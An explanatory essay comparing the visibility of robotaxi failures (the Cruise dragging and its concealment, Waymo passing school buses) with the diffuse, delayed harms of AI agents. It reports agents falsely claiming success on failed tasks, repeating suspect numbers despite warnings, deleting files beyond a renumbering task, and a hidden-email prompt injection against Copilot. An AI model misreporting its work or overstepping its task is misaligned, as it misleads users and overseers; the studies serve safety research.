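# Observable Robotaxi Crashes and the Diffuse, Delayed Harms of AI Agents

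## How incidents teach, and how robotaxis and AI agents differ

Robotaxis and AI agents are AI systems that act without a person approving each step, and both sometimes cause harm. In aviation, healthcare and heavy industry, people have long made technology safer by investigating failures and correcting what went wrong. This incident-driven learning can start only when somebody knows an incident has happened. A robotaxi that hits something usually leaves visible damage and a witness, but an AI agent may enter a wrong figure in a spreadsheet without anyone noticing.

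A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers while an automated driving system, a combination of hardware and software, does all the driving. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week. By September it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October it had roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). California's utilities regulator publishes enough data to reconstruct an average day there. From July to September, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state and drove 33.3 million miles, nearly half of them with no passenger aboard (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An average day had about 44,000 rides, 362,000 miles,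 1,760 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, and two collisions. The regulator counts any contact as a collision, however minor.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as browsers, code, files and accounts. Many agents run on a language model like the one behind ChatGPT. The model reads an instruction and picks an action. Ordinary software passes that action to the tool and returns the result, and the model picks its next action. This repeats until the task is done or the model stops. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives research reports, online purchases and software development as typical jobs. An agent at a small wholesaler, for example, might open sixty supplier emails before nine, match the invoices to orders, enter the amounts in the accounts and queue the payments. In the afternoon it might fix a fault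 in the web shop and write to three customers about late deliveries. An employee would read its summary before going home.

### From a harm to a fix that works

For an incident to make a technology safer, seven things have to happen in order. Harm occurs, someone notices it, someone attributes it to the system, someone reports it to people who can act, and those people find the cause, fix it, and check that the fix worked.

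Safety researchers have drawn up several versions of this chain. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, describes a five-step version by Lindberg and colleagues: reporting, selecting incidents to investigate, investigation, spreading the results, and prevention. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) divides the process into eleven steps. Both versions begin at reporting. That is reasonable in a factory, where a worker who burns a hand knows about the burn and which machine caused it. With AI agents, nobody can take the two earlier links, noticing and attribution, for granted.

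Each link fails in its own way:

- When nobody notices, the harm goes on, and the developer counts the task as a success.
- When people blame the wrong thing, they repair the wrong thing. A firm retrains its bookkeeper while the agent goes on making the same mistake.
- When nobody reports, the knowledge stays with whoever has it. ESReDA adds a further cost: a low count of recorded incidents breeds false confidence, and it biases any statistics that managers use to set priorities.
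- When the analysis stops at the direct cause, the remedy covers one instance. Engineers replace a corroded part and leave alone the maintenance budget that let it corrode.
- When no fix follows, the investigation has changed nothing. In case studies at three Dutch companies, Drupsteen and colleagues found planned actions getting lost among all the other planned actions, and the ones aimed at deeper causes often went undone.
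- When nobody checks the fix, the company believes it has solved the problem. At the same three companies the researchers found no case of anyone evaluating whether an action had prevented later incidents.

Researchers have written most about the analysis step, according to OSHwiki, the European Union's encyclopedia of workplace safety. That may not be where most of the loss occurs. Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed 303 Dutch safety professionals in seven sectors and asked which step was the worst bottleneck in their organisation. The most common answers were evaluation (20%) and reporting (19%). They also asked how well each stage worked in practice. The shares who thought it worked well were 65% for investigating, 60% for planning a remedy, 51% for carrying it out and 38% for evaluating it. Since each stage depends on the one before, the researchers multiplied:

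0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076

By this estimate, organisations use less than a tenth (7.6%) of what they could learn. The estimate is rough because it uses shares of respondents, not of incidents, and treats the four stages as independent. If the same well-run companies do well at every stage, as many as 38% could manage all four. Perfecting the investigations alone would achieve little under either assumption, raising the 7.6% to about 12% and leaving the 38% unchanged.

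The calculation for agents also includes the two earlier links, noticing a harm and tracing it to the agent. If, for illustration, people notice one in five of the harms agents do and trace half of those to the agent, then nine in ten harms drop out before the first step that the Dutch survey measured.

### What "observable" runs together

Harm can be observable in three senses, and calling a robotaxi crash observable and an agent's error unobservable mixes them up. Harm is perceptible if somebody can tell that something is wrong. It is attributable if somebody can establish which system, and which fault in it, caused the harm. It is promptly known if somebody does both in time to limit the damage.

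People can fail to notice a harm, fail to trace it to its cause, or do both too late, and any one of these failures can occur without the others. A supplier may notice at once that an agent's payment never arrived, but blame the bank. An agent's activity log may contain the exact command that corrupted a file, but nobody has a reason to check the log until someone opens the file. An auditor may find an error and trace it to the agent, but only eleven months later.

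Attribution is particularly difficult with agents because the evidence is private and scattered. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the system used, and they note that public incident databases usually lack such material. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signs of an incident may be spread across several companies, such as the model's developer, a cloud provider and the maker of an app built on the model, so no single company sees them all. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure leaves out incidents that both people and monitors missed.

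Once an incident comes to light, its detection lag, the time between its start and its detection, can at least be measured. The European Commission's reporting template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, has separate fields for the two dates.

Harm can also be diffuse, delayed or both. Diffuse harm spreads over many people, files or transactions, and each share is too small to prompt a complaint. Delayed harm appears or becomes known well after the act that caused it. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay by the automation researcher Missy Cummings, includes a photograph of a Waymo car blocking traffic in a San Francisco street, where it had stopped because a back door was not quite shut. That harm was diffuse but immediate. Every driver in the queue knew about it, but few would bother to report a few lost minutes. Harm would be delayed but concentrated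 if an agent wrote a security flaw into one hospital's software and a thief exploited it eight months later. The hospital would bear the whole loss and would notice it. Harm would be both diffuse and delayed if a billing agent overcharged 50,000 customers by 30 cents a month. After a year it would have taken $180,000, but each customer would have lost only $3.60, too little to prompt a complaint.

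Diffuse and delayed harms call for different remedies. Someone has to add up diffuse harm across people who have no contact with one another, while delayed harm mainly requires keeping records long enough. Diffuse harm also makes incidents harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether harm from one model, spread over many people, is one incident or many. A database could count the overcharging agent as one incident, as 50,000, or, under a rule that covers only serious harm to each person, as zero.

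### Four cases

Four simple cases, all of them illustrations, show how the properties combine.

| Case | Can anyone perceive it? | Can anyone attribute it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a parked car | Yes, there is a dent | Yes, if the robotaxi stops or has a record | Minutes or hours |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and touches nobody | Only people on the spot, or a camera | Yes, if someone saw or filmed the car | The same day, or never |
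| An agent deletes a live database | Yes, the service stops working | Usually, from the logs | Minutes |
| An agent alters one figure in a ledger | Hardly, since a wrong figure looks like a right one | Only if the logs survive and someone checks them | The next audit, or never |

The rows do not divide neatly into robotaxis and AI agents. We can learn from an agent deleting a database in much the same way as from a car hitting a parked one. The school-bus case is closer to the ledger case. It is strictly a near miss, since no child was harmed, and without a witness or a recording, nothing on the street would show that it had happened.

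Even a crash into the parked car can be hard to attribute. The car's owner is probably elsewhere, and if the robotaxi drove on, the owner would return to an unexplained dent. Tracing the damage to the robotaxi would then depend on the company's records and its duty to disclose them. In the United States, a federal order called the Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes. Some ledger errors are caught automatically. In double-entry bookkeeping, changing one side of an entry unbalances the books, and accounting software will flag it. But if the same wrong amount is entered on both sides, the books still balance, and this check does not detect the error.

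Real agents have failed both in ways that users noticed and in ways that they didn't. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made changes nobody had asked for and left the computer unusable, which its owner could hardly miss. They also describe an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot in which researchers hid instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. This counts as a near miss because the attackers were researchers, but the user would have been just as unaware of a thief using the same method.

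### Cummings's lessons from self-driving cars

The IEEE Spectrum essay is an early attempt to draw lessons for AI in general from self-driving cars. Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, started from the premise that language models and driving systems both make statistical guesses, one about the next word and the other about the next steering input. She drew five lessons: coding errors replace driving errors; the ways AI fails are hard to predict; statistical guesses are no substitute for judgment under uncertainty; models need maintenance as the world changes; and a fleet can cause trouble that no single car would, as when 20 vehicles from the robotaxi company Cruise lost their connection and jammed traffic.

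Cummings saw the difference between language models and self-driving cars as a matter of stakes: "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you." That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it fits less well once a model has access to a bank account and a command line, because its nonsense can then trigger a payment or delete data. Failures of self-driving cars are still easier to see, though. Much of the essay's evidence consists of crashes identified by month and vehicle make.

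In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise traced the crash to a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct readings from lidar, a laser sensor.

Phantom braking shows that people can misattribute a failure for a long time even when it happens in plain sight on a public road. A car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the car behind runs into it. Both drivers know about the crash at once, but experts at first blamed the drivers behind for following too closely. Suspicion shifted to the software as reports accumulated. By May 2022, NHTSA had 758 complaints about two Tesla models, which were cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis. A year later, Cummings still called the cause a mystery.

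### Kind and wicked learning environments

Psychologists call a learning environment "kind" when experience in it teaches accurate lessons and "wicked" when experience misleads. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) begins with a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his hands were carrying the disease from one patient to the next. He had plenty of feedback, and all of it seemed to confirm his skill.

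Hogarth introduced the terms in 2001 and defined them by the quality of feedback. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the action that produced it. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. The more general 2015 version compares the setting in which people learn, L, with the target setting in which they apply what they learned, T. The environment is kind if L and T match or differ only by random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. They can differ because data are missing, so that L is only a part of T. For example, a manager who hires only applicants scoring above 10 on a test never finds out how the others would have done.

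An agent's developer is in much the same position as that manager. L is the set of failures that people noticed, traced and reported, and T is the set of all failures. L is not a random sample of T, because it leaves out mostly the failures that are hard to notice. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples may not help when a mismatch is systematic, and that it is unclear even in principle how to correct for missing observations. A developer who trains an agent against complaints may therefore reduce the complaints without reducing the mistakes.

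Robotaxis have a kinder learning environment than AI agents, though not an entirely kind one. Cruise's model had learned from ordinary buses and then had to predict the movement of an articulated one, a textbook mismatch between the learning setting (L) and the target setting (T). Random error can also be a problem. Hogarth and his co-authors acknowledge that a kind environment with enough of it can support worse predictions than some wicked ones. This matters for the gravest crashes, which are so rare that a year of driving may contain too few to learn much from.

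The framework describes the judgment of individual people, so applying it to companies and machines is a stretch, though a natural one. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applied it to software in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). He argued that even flawless operators will make errors in a wicked environment, because their experience does not contain the risk, and that builders should therefore make the environment as kind as they can. Some wickedness will remain, because a large system has more possible states than anyone has seen, and in security, attackers try to make past experience a bad guide.

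Still, builders can do a good deal. Railways once depended on drivers to report passing a red signal, and ESReDA describes automatic systems that now record these events as well. The automatic reports are more numerous, contain less context and include some false alarms that take effort to filter out, but they do not depend on drivers reporting themselves.

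## Witnesses, cameras and footage of robotaxi failures

Robotaxis drive on public streets, so other people are usually present when one fails. These bystanders have no stake in the operator's reputation, most carry a camera, and they know from experience what a car should do at a crossing. A company can still conceal part of a failure, as Cruise did in 2023, but it has trouble hiding all of it.

### Who records what

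A passenger who notices hard braking or a wrong turn can film it or complain. But robotaxis drive many of their miles empty, and then the only witnesses are outside the car. Education Week (2026) reported that other children and a crossing guard were nearby when a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV.

Bystanders usually start filming on their phones after something has happened, so their videos show where the car stopped, who is hurt and how long the road stays blocked. Dashcams and cameras on shops, at junctions or on buses are already running, so they can also record the seconds before the incident. Police and firefighters write down what they find, and their reports have official standing.

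The car records the most. After the Cruise crash described below, the car sent the company a three-second clip with sound within moments and a 14-second clip about three minutes later. It also stored a 45-second video from nine cameras and data from its lidar, brakes and wheels. Cruise owned all of this data. The company with the most to lose from a robotaxi crash therefore holds the fullest record of it, while outsiders have fragments. Those fragments still constrain the company, because it cannot know what a stranger has filmed.

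Robotaxis are also easy to recognise. They have conspicuous sensors, usually display the operator's name, and often have nobody in the driver's seat, so a witness knows at once which company to blame, though witnesses sometimes blame it more than it deserves.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Most of the detail about this crash comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), along with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

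At about 9:29 p.m. a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco. She had stepped out against a red light and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan was going about 22 mph and did not brake. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before reaching her, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped for good only because the software registered a fault when one wheel turned differently from the others. Firefighters had to lift the car to free her.

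The Nissan's driver fled, and the first public accounts blamed the autonomous vehicle, which had stayed at the scene. A fire department statement described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and did not mention the Nissan. Later that month, CalMatters (2023), citing media reports, noted that the driver had still not been arrested.

Cruise had the 14-second clip of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. They showed reporters a version that ended before the dragging, and told them that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." When staff drafted that sentence, they did not know it was false.

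Cruise was already receiving evidence of the dragging. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos and saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the robotaxi. The images were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues in the crisis chat that the car had moved again after its first stop, apparently with the woman under it. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. Senior leaders then decided not to correct what they had told the press, and staff kept giving out the false sentence well into the afternoon.

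Cruise planned to play the 45-second video for regulators and answer whatever questions came up. At a meeting to prepare for the call with NHTSA, a company lawyer called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly," but no one brought it up on the call. The video, streamed from an employee's home, froze and blacked out. An hour later, Cruise briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage its officials saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees on that call remembered playing the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the computer was inconclusive.

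The only briefing without technical trouble was at 3:30 p.m., with the city's transport, police and fire officials. They noticed the second movement and had the video replayed up to half a dozen times. When they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, a Cruise employee said yes.

| Audience | What Cruise first provided | When they received the full video or learned of the dragging |
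|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A faulty video playback, 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | Full video at 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | At that meeting |
| The public | A clip that ended too early and a false statement | 6 October, from a *Forbes* article |
| California DMV | A disputed video playback, 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | From another agency, then the full video on 13 October |
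| CPUC | A phone call on 3 October that left out the dragging | Full video on 19 October |

The CPUC's row is disputed too. The Cruise employee who made the call remembered offering to show the video, but the CPUC analyst who took the call said in a sworn declaration that the employee made no such offer. A second CPUC employee declared that Cruise sent the video only in response to a formal request, two weeks after the CPUC made the request.

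Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the Standing General Order calls for a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise gave the job to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first report, filed the day after the crash. The second, filed a week later, said there were no updates. Cruise first included the dragging in its third report, in November.

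### Why the omission did not last

The public learned of the dragging within four days of the crash, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permit after 22 days. The morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer pointed out to colleagues that anyone could work out that the car had moved by comparing footage from before the impact with social media videos showing where it ended up. After the suspension, he wrote that it had been "predictable" that the DMV would find out.

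Nobody seems to have needed to do that detective work. Most of the officials who knew about the dragging learned of it from Cruise's own video. NHTSA received a copy, and a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters that NHTSA had alerted the DMV. City officials watched the video on 3 October, and a city politician described the dragging to *Forbes* the next day, though it is unclear how he knew.

The independent evidence mattered in a less direct way. With an injured woman, a rescue crew and a crowd at the scene, Cruise could not pretend that nothing had happened, and it briefed eight public bodies within a day. Those bodies could talk to one another and ask for the recording, which nobody would have requested if only Cruise had known about the crash.

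The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permit because the cars were not safe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum $7,500 for each of 15 days of withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). A consent order with NHTSA added a $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise amended four earlier crash reports that had lacked details. Federal prosecutors added a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets them revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms. The fines total about $2.1 million, but losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more. The company halted driverless service in every city and cut 24% of its staff.

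Cruise's intent is harder to establish. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The admission is stronger evidence than a finding by a firm Cruise was paying, although companies also settle charges just to end the case.

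Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, thought the conduct it condemned was normal in the technology industry and probably more open than at most large companies there. Luu also pointed out that technology failures rarely get a public investigation this thorough. This is one person's view, but many of the companies that build AI agents belong to that industry.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

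The woman's injuries brought regulators to Cruise, but Waymo's trouble with school buses came to light without a collision. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The footage came from a camera on the bus, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and cited a media report as the reason (Michigan Public, 2025).

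The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own recordings. School Transportation News reported that the district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. Software flags possible violations, and staff at the contractor, BusPatrol, discard the false alarms. District police then review the rest, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes, and mail a citation to the car's registered owner. For a robotaxi that owner is Waymo LLC, so the question of who was driving hardly arises.

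The review found cases going back to the first week of classes in August. No bus driver had reported any of them, a district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The drivers may have been watching the children or been used to cars going past. The cameras recorded the cases, but for weeks nobody checked the recordings for a pattern involving Waymo. The system issues citations one car at a time, so it would not necessarily reveal a pattern.

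Once the district was watching for violations, it could also check Waymo's assurances. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to the company, counted 19 times a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus by 20 November, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while the buses were running, and Waymo declined. By mid-January the count was 24. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week.

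Waymo agreed to a software recall that December. Eleven months later, Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* that NHTSA was questioning whether the recall had worked.

Austin was unusually well placed to notice the violations because the law is clear and the district had already paid for cameras to catch human drivers who break it. A district without cameras might have recorded no passings, no matter how its local robotaxis behaved.

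### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they can also ask the company's remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. With so many signals out, requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars waited in place. A Waymo attorney said in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* that a safety measure had become counterproductive, and that cars needed to be able to proceed without an answer in such conditions.

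Mission Local (2025) reported that videos of stuck cars with their hazard lights on spread online during the failure, and that Waymo suspended service that evening. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The stalled cars did some concentrated harm when they held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Most of the harm was diffuse, falling on drivers and bus passengers who each lost a little time. If each of 1,500 cars delayed 20 people by five minutes, the total delay would be 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

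Everyone could see the failure during the blackout, but nobody outside Waymo could measure its full extent. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Videos couldn't be used to work it out either, because they covered only the places where somebody was filming. The blackout would have slowed traffic even without robotaxis, so a driver stuck in a queue couldn't tell how much of the delay Waymo had caused.

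City officials once kept better track of such delays, which required people whose job included recording them. Before the CPUC approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, transport and fire officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping and impeding traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

### What footage misses

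Cameras are most common where there are many people, and striking clips spread most widely. The Cruise crash happened at a busy downtown intersection and led to 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions. A robotaxi that mounts a kerb on an empty industrial street at 4 a.m. may leave no outside record at all. Even regulators depend partly on what people choose to post. When NHTSA opened its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two were known only from footage on social media. It is not known how many similar incidents went unfilmed.

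Footage also rarely shows why a car did what it did. Cruise's video shows the robotaxi stopping and then moving off again, but Exponent needed the company's internal data to explain why. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it moved off to find somewhere else to stop.

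Near misses are the largest gap in the evidence. A car that passes a cyclist with a few inches to spare leaves no dent and no police report, so the cyclist has nothing to show anyone. The car's sensors may well have recorded the pass, but only the operator can search those recordings, and its software may not have marked it as unusual.

Footage can also exist without becoming public. Correspondence in MuckRock's *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)* shows that the DMV found records matching a request for its videos and reports on the Cruise crash but withheld them as investigatory files.

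### Who would be an agent's bystander?

An AI agent doesn't operate on a public street, so its closest equivalent to a bystander is someone who comes across its results without having asked for them, such as a supplier who receives the wrong payment, a customer who gets a strange email, or a moderator who finds odd edits on a wiki. These people make worse witnesses than a pedestrian because they see only the damage, sometimes long after the act that caused it.

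Suppose an agent pays $3,410 on an invoice for $4,310, and the supplier notices the shortfall. The supplier has little reason to suspect an agent, because the payment came from the customer's bank account, the email announcing it carried the name of somebody in accounts, and people often transpose digits. The supplier will probably write to that person, who may correct the amount, apologise and never ask how the error happened. A person is then blamed for the software's mistake, the reverse of what happened in San Francisco, where the robotaxi was blamed for what the Nissan had done.

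The closest equivalent to Austin's bus cameras would be a record that an outside party keeps for its own purposes, such as the bank's list of payments or the supplier's ledger. The agent's owner cannot quietly rewrite either one, and comparing them with the invoices would expose the error. But the bank's list names the account holder, who may have both a clerk and an agent making payments. Austin could send its citations to Waymo and be fairly sure that software had been driving, because Waymo's cars normally drive themselves. A company could partly solve this problem by giving each agent its own login, so that internal logs show which entries the agent made, but the supplier would still see only the company's name.

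## How agent errors escape notice

Outsiders rarely see an agent's mistakes, so the agent itself, the software around it and whoever reads its summary usually have the first chance to catch them. Some mistakes are easy to notice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent running on Anthropic's language model Claude. The agent was asked to renumber pages, but it deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then acknowledged the deletion.

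A silent failure raises no error or alarm that reaches a person able to act on it, and its output looks like finished work. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 systems of cooperating agents at least 20 times each and found that 75.17% of failures were silent. The answers looked plausible, and only manual inspection revealed the faults. The figure is a share of failures, not of all runs, so even a system that rarely failed could fail silently most of the time when it did. The systems also ran on small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which newer models have long since surpassed.

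### Wrong results that look right

An agent depends on what its tools return. When a tool fails openly, it returns an error message, which the agent only has to read. When a tool returns a wrong value in the right format, the agent has to infer the error from context, for example by noticing that a fuel reading exceeds the tank's capacity.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much difference an error message makes. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings, including a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform. In some trials, software between the agent and its tools returned one explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter). In others, it let the call go through but altered one result by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. In the rest, it did nothing.

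The study tested six models, a standard version and a "reasoning" version (which works through a problem before answering) from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The analysis covered 1,694 of the 1,920 trials and excluded the rest because the planned fault never occurred in them. A separate AI model, which was not told whether there was a fault, read each tool result and what the agent wrote next, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

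| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The 58.8% in the middle row may overstate how often agents noticed wrong values, because the last row shows that they also objected to 26.8% of results that were fine. If we assume they would have objected to that share of results regardless, they reacted to about 88% of the remaining explicit errors but only about 44% of the remaining wrong values.

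Two obvious remedies did not help. One was to use reasoning models, which flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts. The other was to add a line to the prompt telling the model to check after every call whether the result was what it expected. In a further test by Kraishan on the two Claude models, the detection rate for wrong values was 60.6% without this line and 59.6% with it.

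The wrong values seemed to have little effect on the simulated system's final state. After a wrong value, that state matched the one from a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. This measure covers only what the agent changed in the system, so it misses errors in what the agent tells the user. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account balance and repeats it misinforms the user but leaves the system in the correct state.

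In the experiment, an agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing, and the AI judge agreed with a human coder on only 86% of the trials that both assessed. The models were small or fairly old by late 2026, and a researcher had planted the faults. The gap could well be a different size for a current model working in a real company.

### When a warning is not enough

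Real services return wrong results too. Agents often get data through an API, an interface that lets one program request information from another. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent 15 public research APIs queries containing mistakes an agent might make, such as a slightly misnamed filter. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned a count of everything in the database, with the standard code for success. One count was 691 times too large. When other mistakes, such as a typo in a date, are included, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently at least once.

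To see what agents do with such answers, the researchers built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only totals, so agents could not check the records themselves, and repeating a faulty query gave the same wrong total. Seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. Three newer OpenAI models averaged 70.2%, ranging from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 89.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

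There is a way to catch these faults without knowing the right answer. For any two conditions A and B, the counts should satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the catalogue holds 120 red items, 30 of them large. A service that ignores the size filter returns 120 items when asked for large red items, and 120 again when asked for red items that are not large. The two counts should add up to 120, but they add up to 240, so the service cannot be answering the queries correctly. The researchers had the harness, the code that runs the agent's tool calls, send these extra queries automatically.

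The harness could then do several things with a count that failed the check:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, seven open-weight models |
|---|---|
| No check at all | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn it and allow the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% |

The warning had little effect, although the agents had clearly processed it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning but still gave the number. Allowing agents to give no number greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Results for the newer models were just as uneven. A warning cut Sol's error rate from 89.4% to 11.3%, while Luna's rose slightly. Withholding the count brought the error rates of all three OpenAI models to 1.4% or less.

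So a failure can stay hidden from the user even after software has detected it, because the agent gives the suspect number as its answer. Withholding the number makes the failure visible but doesn't usually produce the right answer. With withholding, 95.8% of the faulty runs ended in "cannot be determined", and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. For most purposes that is still better, because somebody who gets no number knows to look for one. Accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%.

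The check misses some faults, such as those that distort all three counts consistently, because the counts still add up. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing the method, and on these, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A variant designed to repair bad counts by another route returned 49 wrong numbers marked as verified.

Some of the protection is simple. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name changed, and 89.8% of the answers were wrong. Rejecting any parameter missing from the API's published list cut that to 21.0%, about the same rate as with the full method. The companies that run these APIs could add this check themselves, and every agent using the APIs would then get a readable error message.

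### False success

Users often read only the agent's own account of its work. False success occurs when an agent reports that a task is done but the records show it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent telling a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of one. The customer has no reason to ask again until a card statement arrives without the refund.

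Advani examined recordings from two benchmarks whose grading does not depend on what the agent wrote. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and compares the final database with the state it should be in. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced 9,876 conversations, of which 1,730 failed. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success at the end of 45–48% of the failures. Across all three settings, it did so in 616 conversations, or 36% of failures and 6% of all conversations. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

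The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents do personal chores in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. At the end of each run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent wrote "success".

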